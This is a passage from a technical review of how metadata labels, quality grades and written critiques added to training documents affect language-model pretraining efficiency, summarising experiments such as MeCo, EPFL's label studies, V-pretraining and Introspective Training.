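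### What the label has to contain

Gao and colleagues then varied the label and kept the rest of the method the same.

| Label before each document | Example | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Last part of the domain name | org | 56.2 |
| Commonest 0.2% of domains (42% of the text) | en.wikipedia.org, or "unknown" | 56.4 |
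| Commonest 2% of domains (65% of the text) | en.wikipedia.org, or "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Random string for each domain | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

The random strings worked as well as real names. Each domain had its own string, so all pages from Wikipedia still shared a label. But the strings removed any clue that two domains were related, such as the word "news" in both names or the ending that many university domains share.

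The groups must be fairly small, since domain endings such as "org" and "com" produced about half the gain. Gao and colleagues also concluded that labelling rare domains helps, because labelling only the common ones gave lower scores. However, labelling 65% of the text worked no better than labelling 42%, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point may not mean much.

The topic labels are more relevant to evaluative labels than the addresses are, because a judge model produced them from the text itself. For each document, it generated a phrase of a few words from up to the first 1,024 tokens. These labels worked almost as well as addresses, so a useful label does not have to come from outside the document. However, producing the topic labels took about as much compute as the pretraining itself.

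Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the gain. The model may learn which groups contain useful text and prioritise them, as in the experiments with biographies. Or the grouping may help it form a more organised internal representation of the data, even if it doesn't learn which groups are better. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

### Finer and coarser labels

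A group at the Swiss university EPFL published similar experiments in two papers. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, they trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A random 90% of documents had a label. The label was empty for the other 10% and at test time. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues used the same setup to test more detailed labels.

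The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks, mostly with five solved examples in the prompt before each question. The scores without examples come only from the first paper.

| Label before each document | Possible values | Five examples in prompt | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | One per page | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| Coarse quality score | 3 | 46.6 | 45.8 |
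| Fine quality score | About 26 | 47.3 | |
| Coarse topic and format | 576 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| Fine topic and format | Unlimited | 47.3 | |
| Five identical empty tokens | 1 | 47.1 | |

The model trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's final score, 40% fewer than the standard model used. Quality scores, from a classifier that rated each page's educational value, made no difference when rounded to 3, 4 or 5. The unrounded scores, on a scale from 25 to 50, also saved 40% of the tokens. Fine-grained topic labels, which a language model wrote in its own words, saved 20%.

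These results agree with the earlier finding that "org" was too coarse a label. They also limit what the first EPFL paper can show about evaluative labels, because it found no benefit from quality scores but tested only rounded ones.

Fan and colleagues did three training runs for every kind of label that beat the standard model, and averaged the results. This makes it less likely that those labels did better by chance. But the standard model's score is the same as in the first paper and comes from a single run. If that run was unusually poor, all the gains in the table are too large.

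*URLs Help, Topics Guide* also reports an attempt to reproduce MeCo with its cooldown. The model averaged 46.7 with examples and 46.2 without, no better than ordinary training. The paper suggests differences in the datasets, models and testing software as possible reasons. The evidence is more consistent for mixing in unlabelled documents throughout training, which improved scores in both groups' experiments.

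The gains from useful labels did not add up when the labels were combined. A model given both the address and the coarse quality score averaged 46.1, below the standard model. A model given the address and the fine quality score learned faster at first but lost that advantage by the end of training. The first paper suggests that the labels sort documents in conflicting ways.

Fan and colleagues also trained models on separate parts of the address. Models trained with the domain name alone scored 47.2, and those trained with the part after it, which often resembles a title, scored 46.9. Neither matched the full address, whereas the domain name alone had been enough in the MeCo experiments. Training with only the opening "https" gave 46.6, the lowest of the three, even though the model directed most of its attention there, so attention is a poor guide to which part of a label helps.

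**Empty tokens.** The last row of the table shows that a small gain need not come from the information in a label. Fan and colleagues put the same five new tokens, which contained no information about the document, before 90% of the training sequences. The average still rose by 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for full addresses. The markers that surround each label had no effect by themselves. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to the five tokens differed between low- and high-quality documents, and they concluded that it had learned to group documents by quality without being given a label.

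Coarse labels are still useful for controlling what a model writes. When the EPFL group supplied a suitable topic and format at test time, the score of the model trained with those labels rose from 46.7 to 47.5. The group could also strengthen a label's influence by amplifying the difference between the predictions with and without it. With a fashion blog label amplified this way, a model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

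The meaning of a label can also matter more when the model receives it at test time. *MAPLE* (2026) tested models trained on news with questions whose correct answer depends on the country. The models did modestly but consistently better when source information was included in pretraining as well as with the question, rather than only with the question. The web address probably contributed most, partly because it often includes a country code. This result does not show that labels in pretraining help a model that is tested without them.

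### Why labels can hurt on short prompts

In the EPFL experiments, full addresses raised the average by about one point when the prompt contained five examples, but by only 0.2 points when it contained none. The main tests of MeCo also used five examples, so its one-third saving applies to that format. Experiments with artificial languages suggest why prompt length matters.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simple way to think about the problem. Suppose a training set contains text from Wikipedia and Reddit, and f stands for the source. Without a label, the model's prediction can be written as

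p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text), summed over the two sources.

The first factor is the model's prediction given the source, and the second is its estimate of how likely that source is. Suppose the next word is "lol" 0.01% of the time on Wikipedia and 2% of the time on Reddit. If the model is 95% sure the text is from Wikipedia, it should give "lol" a probability of about 0.1%. If it can't tell the two sources apart, it should give "lol" about 1%.

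A label supplies f, so training on labelled documents improves the first factor but gives the model little practice at estimating the second. The model needs both at test time, when it has no label.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for generating sentences by replacing symbols. Each sentence started as one symbol. In each of five rounds, a program replaced every symbol with two or three others, using one of two sets of rules. The five choices of rules gave 32 possible grammars, and the label revealed the first one, the first three or all five choices. Half of the training sentences had labels, while the other half and all the test sentences had blanks instead.

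Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it could complete it grammatically.

| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with detailed labels almost always failed with a five-token prompt, but matched or beat the unlabelled model with prompts of 25 tokens or more. Labels that revealed one or three choices gave the best results. Revealing all five brought no clear benefit at any prompt length.

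To find out what had gone wrong, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five choices revealed, but much better on the unlabelled model. By 50 to 100 tokens, the gap had largely closed. The labelled models had not learned to infer the grammar from only a few tokens, but longer prompts made the inference easy enough for them.

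The complete failure on short prompts is puzzling because all the models had nearly the same next-token loss when tested without labels, even at the fifth token. Models with equal losses should produce grammatical sentences about equally often if they sample each token from their predicted probabilities. The failure may therefore depend partly on how the researchers generated the completions.

The same pattern appears in real text, but it is weaker. Without examples in the prompt, the EPFL model trained with coarse quality scores scored 0.9 points below the standard model, and the one trained with coarse topics scored 0.4 points below. With five examples, both were about level with the standard model. These are single runs. Prompt length also may not be the only cause, because the examples show the model what form the answer should take.

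The grammar study suggests a risk for alignment labels. A model trained on harmful text that always has a harm tag in front of it gets less practice at recognising harm without the tag, and may do worse when a short request contains few clues.

### Source labels in a large model

Developers have already used source labels in much larger training runs. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token, pretrained on about 17.6 trillion tokens. Each training example began with a readable label giving its content type, language, subject area and source. For the first 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun also trained the model to predict the labels. It then kept the labels in the context but excluded them from the loss, reasoning that the model had by then learned to use them and that training should concentrate on the text.

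StepFun's run shows that the method is practical at scale, but it provides no evidence of a speed-up. StepFun chose to use labels based on earlier research and did not report a comparison with an unlabelled model. Its published pretraining ablations (experiments that change one component at a time) tested parts of the attention mechanism. By the 6NT rule, the run used about 300 times as much compute as the largest labelled run by Gao and colleagues. It is unknown whether a saving of 20–40% would persist at that scale.

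## Does learning to predict a label help the main task?

A label placed after a document can speed up training only through what the model learns in order to predict the label. There is less evidence for this effect than for the benefit of placing source addresses before the text, and the measured gains are smaller.

### When a second loss helps

A model that learns two tasks at once minimises a combined objective:

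L_total = L_main + λ · L_label

L_main is the loss on the text, L_label is the loss on the label, and λ sets the weight of the label loss. A developer who adds a label to the end of each document gives every token the same weight. A one-token label after a 1,000-token document is about 0.1% of the tokens the model has to predict.

Whether the label helps depends on the gradients of the two losses. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters, θ, a small distance η against the gradient. After a step on the label loss alone, the main loss is approximately

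L_main(θ − η g_label) ≈ L_main(θ) − η (g_main · g_label).

The inner product g_main · g_label multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A small enough step on the label loss alone lowers the main loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. A step on the combined loss lowers the main loss by about η(‖g_main‖² + λ g_main · g_label). The first term is the progress the model would make by training on the main loss alone, so a harmful label usually slows progress on the main task without reversing it.

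Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. The main loss is (a − 3)² + (b − 1)², which starts at 10, with a gradient of (−6, −2) at that point.

- A helpful label has the loss (a − 2)² and the gradient (−4, 0). The inner product with the main gradient is 24.
- A harmful label has the loss (a + 1)² and the gradient (2, 0). The inner product is −12.

With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, one step gives these results:

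| Loss used for the step | New a | New b | Main loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main only | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.40 |
| Main and helpful label | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.64 |
| Main and harmful label | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.40 |

A step of 0.16 on the main loss alone would have reduced that loss to 4.62, so the helpful label is less valuable than it looks. Some of the benefit of an agreeing gradient comes from taking a larger step, which a developer can do with no extra compute by raising the learning rate.

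The label also stops helping once a passes 2, because the label loss then pulls a back while the main loss still pulls it towards 3. If λ stays at 1, training settles at a = 2.5 and the main loss never falls below 0.25. A developer would do better to reduce λ or drop the label before training ends.

### From multitask learning to a gradient test

Rich Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997) gives the classic explanation of why extra tasks can help. A network trained on related tasks through shared layers has to learn features that work for all of them, and these features are less likely to fit chance patterns in the data for any one task. In one example, Caruana trained a network to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk. Laboratory results would have helped, but they arrive too late to serve as inputs, so he trained the network to predict them as additional outputs. Like an appended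 label, the results were privileged information used as a target.

Jonathan Baxter quantified the benefit in theoretical work in the 1990s. If n tasks share a representation, the number of examples needed per task scales roughly as a + b/n, where a is the number needed to learn one task once the representation exists and b is the number needed to learn the representation. With a = 1,000 and b = 9,000, a single task needs 10,000 examples, two tasks need 5,500 each, and ten need 1,900 each.

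Baxter's argument offers only limited support for adding labels to pretraining data. Predicting the next token of web text already involves grammar, arithmetic, geography and thousands of other tasks, so n is large before the developer adds any label, and one more task hardly changes b/n. To help much, a label would have to train some part of the representation that ordinary text trains slowly.

Both accounts assume that the tasks are related, which is hard to know in advance. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, proposed checking during training. Their method computes the cosine similarity between the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses (their inner product divided by the product of their lengths) and ignores the auxiliary loss whenever the similarity is negative. They proved that training still converges on the main task,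 but not that it converges faster.

In one experiment, the main task was to recognise one class of image and the auxiliary task was to recognise another. Gradient similarity was higher for similar classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, than for unrelated ones, such as Komodo dragons and traffic lights, for which it was mostly negative. Adding a similar class helped the model early in training but left its final accuracy about the same. Adding an unrelated class lowered accuracy throughout training when the two losses had equal weight. The gradient test prevented this harm, but only after about 15,000 steps.

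In a second experiment, which resembles the worked example, an agent learned to find rewards in a small grid world with advice from a teacher trained on a version with additional, larger rewards. The advice helped at first but later misled the agent. With the gradient test, the agent matched the score from ordinary training in a third of the steps and eventually scored about three times as much. But when the teacher was perfect, the agent did worse with the test than when it always followed the teacher, because noisy gradient estimates led it to reject good advice.

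Du and colleagues also point out that the test is local. A step that raises the main loss now might build a feature that lowers it later. If the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, the second loss only raises the effective learning rate. Most of the lasting benefit therefore has to come from partly aligned gradients, where the label improves features that the model would have learned more slowly from the main loss alone.

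### Appended labels in pretraining

Fan and colleagues tested appended labels in the same setup as prepended ones, training on 100 billion tokens. The test prompts contained no labels or markers, so these runs needed no cooldown.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
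| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 | 47.3 |

The model trained with the coarse quality score or the fine topic label appended matched the standard model's final average score across nine benchmarks after 80 billion tokens, 20% fewer than the standard model used. The best prepended labels reduced the number of tokens needed by 40%.

The coarse quality score helped only when it came after the text. A score of 3, 4 or 5 placed before the text contains almost no information about the words that follow. When the score comes after the text, the model has to assess the whole passage to predict it. Fan and colleagues suggest that this encourages the model to compress the important features of the text into its internal state.

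These gains are tentative because they were measured against a single run of the standard model. The coarse score added 0.4 points, the same as placing five meaningless tokens before the text. More than half of the total gain from fine topic labels came from one benchmark, LAMBADA, which requires the model to predict the last word of a passage.

The size of the saving is also hard to explain by adding up gradients. If a label token and a text token had gradients of similar size, a one-token score per 1,000 tokens could add only about 0.1% to each step's progress, even if the gradients pointed in exactly the same direction. A 20% saving would need much larger label gradients, or changes to the representation that build up over many steps. Labels may also have made training steadier, since Fan and colleagues saw larger spikes in the standard run than in the labelled runs that outperformed it.

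The fine quality score, a number from 25 to 50, worked less well as a prediction target than the coarse score. A model could get the same benefit by predicting only the first digit, but this model learned to predict both digits accurately. Fan and colleagues suspect that it became too specialised in scoring documents, at the expense of other skills.

They looked for evidence of over-specialisation with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property of a document from the model's internal state, usually at the 100th token. Probes on the model trained on fine scores predicted quality slightly better and topic worse than probes on the model trained on coarse scores, especially in the early layers, which fits over-specialisation. The benchmarks are weaker evidence, because the coarse-score model's whole advantage comes from Social IQA, where it scored 40.6 and the fine-score model scored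 36.5. On the other eight benchmarks, the fine-score model was ahead by less than 0.1 points on average.

Probes for authorship, topic and quality all did better on models trained with the successful labels than on the standard model, so the labels changed what the models represent. But a probe only detects that information is present, and the model may not use that information to predict text.

Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to the five meaningless tokens varied with the quality of the document, but they found no such clear separation by topic or format. The model never had to predict these tokens, so it apparently learned to distinguish levels of quality from ordinary text prediction alone. A quality label may therefore mostly speed up something the model would learn anyway.

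A model with the address before the text and the coarse quality score after it gained no more than a model with the address alone. Label tasks can interfere with each other even in a much simpler setting. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French language models, trained a classifier to predict both the quality and the subject area of web pages. The paper dropped the subject task because this classifier did worse than one trained on quality alone.

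### Should the model learn to predict a prepended label?

Developers disagree about whether a label in front of the text should count towards the loss. Cui and colleagues counted it in pretraining, while Fan and colleagues excluded it from the loss. Gao and colleagues also excluded it, and their benchmark scores fell slightly when they included it.

The chain rule explains why the choice should matter less here than for an appended label. When the label comes at the start of a document, the model has no text to infer it from. It can learn only how common each label is or, for a written critique, what critiques usually look like, and neither requires it to understand the document.

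Cui and colleagues included the label in the loss so that the model could learn how the feedback relates to the document. But the model already learns this by predicting the text with the label in view, even if the developer leaves the label out of the loss. In their fine-tuning runs, the label was in the system message (the instructions that precede a conversation), which the loss already excluded, and average scores still rose on all three datasets.

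The studies differ in their labels, data and model sizes, so comparing their results can't settle whether learning to predict a label helps the main task. Predicting a short label takes up little of the training whether it helps or not. Critiques of several dozen tokens take up more, and the model has to predict them before it has seen the document they discuss.

### Choosing targets by their gradients

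A developer can use the inner product to design the training target as well as to test an existing label. Ke and Fanti (2026) observe in *Pre-training isn't bitter enough* that developers normally find out whether a training recipe works only after a complete run. Their method, V-pretraining, provides feedback during the run. They describe it in full in *Learning What to Predict* (2026).

It adds a small second network, the task designer, and works in four steps:

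1. The main model receives a batch of ordinary text. For each position, the designer proposes a soft target, which spreads some probability over the true next token and a few alternatives the model already considers likely.
2. The program computes the gradient that this target would produce, and the gradient of the loss on a small set of example problems.
3. It adjusts the designer to increase the inner product of the two gradients.
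4. The main model trains on the text with the adjusted targets. It never trains directly on the example problems.

A soft target might give the true token 90% and two alternatives 6% and 4%, where ordinary training gives the true token 100%.

Ke and Fanti applied the method to Qwen models that had already finished their original pretraining. They trained the models on worked mathematics solutions and took the feedback from 1,024 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The standard models had the same training time on the same hardware, so they could process more text.

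| Model | Standard training | V-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 19.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 56.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 65.3 | 66.2 |

The scores are percentages of GSM8K test problems solved. The largest gain, from 22.2 to 29.6, came from a single run of a newer model with 0.5 billion parameters. Among the Qwen1.5 models, which had repeated runs, the gain was smaller for larger models.

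The controls separate the effect of the feedback's content from that of the mechanics. With the 4-billion-parameter model, replacing the feedback gradient with random vectors gave 54.3, and spreading probability evenly over the alternatives gave 54.6, both below standard training. Soft targets based on the model's own predictions, without any feedback, gave 57.6, so they account for almost half of the gain. The remaining 1.4 points are about the size of the variation between runs. When Ke and Fanti removed text that closely resembled the test problems, the advantage fell from 2.5 points to 0.8.

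Agreement with one task also does not guarantee agreement with others. The smallest model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 38.1 to 35.0, while the two larger models' scores barely changed. Computing the extra gradients reduced tokens processed per second by 9.4%.

V-pretraining provides modest evidence that a training signal chosen for gradient agreement can outperform a random one, though its feedback comes from the same skill that improved. It does not test labels, so it leaves open whether a moral label's gradient agrees with that of general text prediction when nobody has designed it to.

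### When a moral judgement should agree with prediction

None of these studies measured the gradient of a moral label, so any answer has to start from what the two tasks require.

Suppose a harm tag follows the landlord's advice to bill for the whole carpet. To predict the tag from the meaning of the post, the model has to represent that the landlord knows something the tenant doesn't and that the tenant will lose money as a result. The same facts help to predict ordinary text, such as the tenant's angry review, a ruling on the deposit, or the next scene in a novel about a swindler. If the model still represents these facts poorly, training on either loss should improve the representation, so the inner product of the two gradients should be positive.

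As with a prepended tag, the words "harmful" and "harmless" hardly matter here. The benefit comes from the distinction between honest and dishonest advice.

Agreement is less likely when the model can predict the tag from surface clues. Many harmful documents contain slurs or the names of weapons, which a model learns to recognise early, so the label loss and its gradient become small. Subtle cases like the landlord's post leave more to learn, but a judge model is more likely to mislabel them. Random mistakes add noise to the gradient, and systematic ones are worse. If the judge marks every frank discussion of crime as harmful, the model learns to predict that mistake, which is of little use for predicting anything else.

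Adding a written comment can conflict with learning to predict ordinary text. The real replies under the landlord's post might be "Works every time" and "Did this last year". If a developer adds a disapproving comment in the same place, training makes disapproval more likely there and the real replies less likely. That may be good for alignment, but it raises the loss on ordinary text. Putting a marker before the comment reduces the conflict, because the model can learn to write such comments only after the marker.

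For many labels, the inner product may be close to zero. In a model with billions of parameters, the gradients of unrelated tasks are nearly perpendicular, and a short tag contributes little to the total loss. Before paying for a full labelled run, a developer could check this by measuring the inner product between the gradients of the tag loss and the loss on held-out text at several points in training, then repeating the measurement with the tags shuffled among documents. A clearly higher inner product for the real tags would be a reason to run the full experiment, although agreement at single steps can't establish how much training the label would save.

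## Do quality judgements cut the cost of training?

Fan and colleagues found that prepending quality scores brought a small gain at best. Cui and colleagues, at NVIDIA and three American universities, report much larger gains from grades on a five-step scale. They report using up to 2.8 times less compute, even after counting the compute for writing the labels, but only when a prefix is added at test time to request good text.

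### How Introspective Training works

Cui and colleagues call their method Introspective Training. The judge model scores each document on five criteria and writes a critique of one or two sentences. One geometry text, an analysis of the statement "If I live in Los Angeles, then I live in California", got 5 for efficiency, 2 for expertise and 3 overall.

The developer puts either the overall grade or the critique in front of the document. At test time, the prefix can be a grade, such as "[high]", or a critique of an imaginary excellent text, such as "Flawless accuracy and deep expertise."

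The main runs trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on Dolmino, a mix of about 106 billion tokens that includes web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. In most runs, only one collection of mathematics and one of code had labels. These two collections make up 15% of Dolmino but about 22% of the training tokens, because the model trained on the mathematics twice. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

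| Starting point | Ordinary training | Grades on mathematics and code | Grades on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 43.1 | 48.7 | |
| After 95 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining | 46.8 | 53.1 | 53.2 |

Mathematics and programming account for most of the improvement. In the run that started from random parameters, the score on GSM8K rose from 35.8 to 50.2, and the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 42.2 to 53.9. Reading comprehension scores barely changed, and the score on one science test fell by 2 points.

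On average, labelling 15% of the data seems to work as well as labelling all of it, but the results differ widely by benchmark. The model with labels on everything scored 68.5 on GSM8K, compared with 41.2 for the model with labels on mathematics and code only. Dolmino contains the GSM8K training questions, and Cui and colleagues suggest that labelling those questions strengthened the effect of the prefix on the test. On the other seven benchmarks, the average gain was 5.5 points with selective labels and 1.8 with labels on everything.

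The 2.8-fold saving comes from a narrower experiment that continued training the model on a single collection of mathematics or code for up to 16 passes. With ordinary training, performance levels off when the text is repeated, so catching up with a slightly better model takes a lot of compute. The saving in programming was similar on the Dolmino mix, which the model went through about once. But scores on the four tests of general knowledge, science and reading rose by only 1.5 points on average.

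### Later checkpoints and fine-tuning

Cui and colleagues also tried the method on a 12-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens. They trained it on up to 34 billion more tokens of mathematics or code and kept the best checkpoint. HumanEval and MBPP are tests of short programming tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
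| + ordinary training | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| + labelled training | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| + ordinary training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| + labelled training | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

Labelled training from the 12-trillion-token checkpoint gave the best score on all four tests. From the later checkpoint, the extra mathematics made the model worse at mathematics with or without labels, though the loss on GSM8K was 4.6 points with labels and 13.8 without. In programming, the labelled model gained 11 points on HumanEval, but on MBPP it scored below both the starting checkpoint and the model given ordinary training.

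Cui and colleagues note that the labelled model trained from the 12-trillion-token checkpoint beat the 18-trillion-token checkpoint on HumanEval, by 65.8 to 59.0. On that test, a short specialised stage helped more than another six trillion tokens of general text. In mathematics, however, the 18-trillion-token checkpoint was well ahead.

The gains were smaller in fine-tuning on example answers. Average scores rose from 36.5 to 37.7, from 49.2 to 50.0 and from 43.7 to 45.4 on three datasets. Developers have usually selected such examples carefully already, so most of them get similar grades. To separate them better, Cui and colleagues had the judge compare examples in pairs, with seven comparisons for each example, on the third dataset. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each example a strength γ such that

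probability that i beats j = exp(γᵢ) / (exp(γᵢ) + exp(γⱼ)).

An example whose strength is one unit higher than another's should win 73% of their comparisons. Grades based on these strengths raised the average on that dataset to 46.1.

### What happens without the prefix

The most informative result about learning speed comes from testing one model with different prefixes. The model was trained with grades on Dolmino's mathematics and code.

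| Prefix at test time | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8 |
| Low | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 |
| Medium | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 |
| High | 51.7 |

The ordinary model also averaged 46.8, and without a prefix the labelled model scored within 2 points of it on each of the eight benchmarks. The grades therefore had not reduced the amount of training needed for a model tested without labels.

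The models that trained on a single collection were less consistent. Without a prefix, they scored 4.3 points higher than ordinary models on GSM8K and 1.9 higher on HumanEval, but 3.7 lower on MATH and 9.5 lower on MBPP. However, a separate analysis by Cui and colleagues of programming errors implies that the MBPP gap was only about 2 points.

These tests may understate what the models learned, because Cui and colleagues did not end training with a cooldown on unlabelled text, which Gao and colleagues' model had needed to do well without its labels. Most of the training text in the Dolmino run had no labels, but nearly all of the unlabelled text came from outside the two labelled collections. The model may therefore have treated a mathematics question without a grade as text from a less useful source. Adding a final stage of unlabelled mathematics and code would show whether the grades had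 produced a lasting gain.

### Asking for a high score

Cui and colleagues took their idea from reward-conditioned learning, in which a model learns to predict behaviour from the reward it earned and is then asked for behaviour that earns a high reward. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with random walks on a network of points. Each step earns a reward of −1 until the walk reaches its goal. The model learns to predict the next step from the current position and the total reward still to come. When asked for the highest possible reward, it finds the shortest path, although its training data contained only random walks.

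*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) applied the same principle to a language model's tone. The method scored the model's own outputs for toxicity, sorted them into five groups of equal size and put a token for the group in front of each output. After training on these, the model received the token for the least toxic group. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% for the original GPT-2 model to 3.5%. The text became slightly less fluent, as its perplexity under a larger model rose from 11.3 to 12.5.

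A formula from Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, explains why the prefix matters so much. For graded text, it becomes

p(text | grade) = p(text) · p(grade | text) / p(grade).

A model that has learned the grades perfectly takes the ordinary distribution of text and gives more weight to text that would earn the requested grade.

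Suppose 40% of the training data's solutions to one kind of problem are correct. The judge gives a high grade to half of the correct solutions and a tenth of the wrong ones, so 26% of all solutions have a high grade. Of these, 77% (0.20 / 0.26) are correct, compared with 27% of the rest. A model asked for high-grade text should therefore produce a correct solution 77% of the time. If no grade is requested, it should mix the two groups in their original proportions and be correct 40% of the time.

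An ordinary model would also be right 40% of the time, so reward-conditioned learning predicts that the labelled model will match the ordinary one when it is given no prefix, as it did on Dolmino. Privileged information should improve the predictions that the model makes without the label, so Cui and colleagues' results fit reward-conditioned learning better.

Written feedback has the same effect. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own answers, each preceded by a written critique. On 500 problems from MATH, the model scored 68.5% when asked for an answer that would earn praise and 17.1% when asked for one that would earn harsh criticism. The original model scored 63.8%, so most of the difference came from worse answers when the prompt asked for them, and the improvement over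 the original model was under 5 points.

Part of the gain in programming came from the presence of a grade rather than its meaning. On MBPP, the Dolmino model scored 52.1 without a prefix and between 59.4 and 61.5 with any of the five grades, and "low" did as well as any other. Only the mathematics and code collections had grades in training, so any grade worked as a label for text from those sources. The meaning did matter on GSM8K, where the model scored 21.2 with "low", 30.9 without a prefix and 43.9 with "high".

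The formula also shows why asking for the best grade can fail. If few documents have that grade, the model has little text to learn its meaning from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error that is proportional to 1/α, where α is the smallest share of the data with the requested score in any situation. Only about 3.5% of documents had the top grade in the code collection that Cui and colleagues used for specialised training. A model trained on that collection scored 36.0 on HumanEval when asked for "high", about the same as a model trained the ordinary way, but 44.8 when asked for "medium-low".

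The judging criteria may also have contributed. Cui and colleagues wrote them for general text and suspect that they rewarded conventional, heavily structured code. With the "high" prefix, 11.7% of the model's MBPP programs failed because of library import errors, compared with 4.1% with "medium-low".

### How much depends on the choice of prefix?

Cui and colleagues chose the grade after seeing how each one performed on the benchmarks. On Dolmino, "medium-high" did best, scoring 6.3 points above the ordinary model. A developer who had picked "high" in advance would have gained 4.9 points.

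The search was wider for critiques. A coding agent prepared 50 candidates, and Cui and colleagues tested all of them on the benchmarks. The best averaged 55.7, compared with 53.1 for grades. They present this difference as evidence that written feedback is more effective.

However, they gave the ordinary model the same choice of prefixes, and a critique raised its average from 46.8 to 49.6. Its score on MATH rose by 9 points, although this model had never trained on critiques. Each kind of label should be compared with an ordinary model that has the same kind of prefix:

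| Label and prefix | Ordinary model | Labelled model | Gain | Gain without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 46.8 | 53.1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Critique | 49.6 | 55.7 | 6.1 | 2.7 |

By this measure, training on critiques was no better than training on grades, and it was worse on the benchmarks other than GSM8K. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that written feedback contains more information than a single score and costs less than a full demonstration. However, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that models may also learn to follow incorrect critiques.

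Even with the same search for both models, the comparison still somewhat favours the labelled model. Its scores vary more with the prefix, so it gains more from choosing the best of many. Choosing the prefix on a separate set of questions would have avoided this. Luo and colleagues instead drew a piece of positive feedback at random for each question.

The prefix also changes how a model writes, which can make a benchmark misleading. On the original MBPP, the labelled model's score fell from 49.6 without a prefix to 21.8 with "high", mainly because the model gave functions more descriptive names, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume" where the test required "find_Volume". Cui and colleagues changed the test so that the prompt supplied the name, and used the new version for both models. This was a reasonable correction, but a developer who adds such a prefix to a working system could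 have similar problems.

The size of the gain is also uncertain for two other reasons. First, Cui and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, and the variation may be large on GSM8K. Their ordinary model scored 35.8 when it trained on Dolmino alone, but only 29.7 when it had trained on 95 billion other tokens first. Second, the judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a capable model that has itself been post-trained. Its grades may pass on some of what it learned in training, and the compute comparison includes the compute used to grade the documents but not the compute used to train the judge. No independent replication of Introspective Training appears to have come out by early December 2026.

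### Would filtering do as well?

A developer who has paid for grades could use them in simpler ways than adding labels, such as removing the worst documents or giving the best ones more weight in the loss. The ordinary model in Cui and colleagues' experiments didn't use the grades at all, so comparing against it can't show whether labels are the best use of them.

Cui and colleagues tested filtering once, by training models on only the top grade of their mathematics collection, the top two grades or the top three. Including lower grades helped, and the model trained on only the top grade got worse after about 10²¹ operations, probably because it had overfitted to a small set of texts. The test shows that discarding too much text is harmful when training repeats what is left. It does not compare labels with filtering alone, because every document still had its grade in front of it. Cui and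 colleagues also report no run that reweighted documents by grade.

Studies in other settings suggest that filtering is a strong competitor:

- **Simulated movement.** Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with simple imitation of the best-scoring part of the data. On one walking task, imitating the top quarter scored 80.9 and Decision Transformer scored 74.0. On a hopping task, Decision Transformer was slightly ahead. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the two methods need data at a similar rate in theory.
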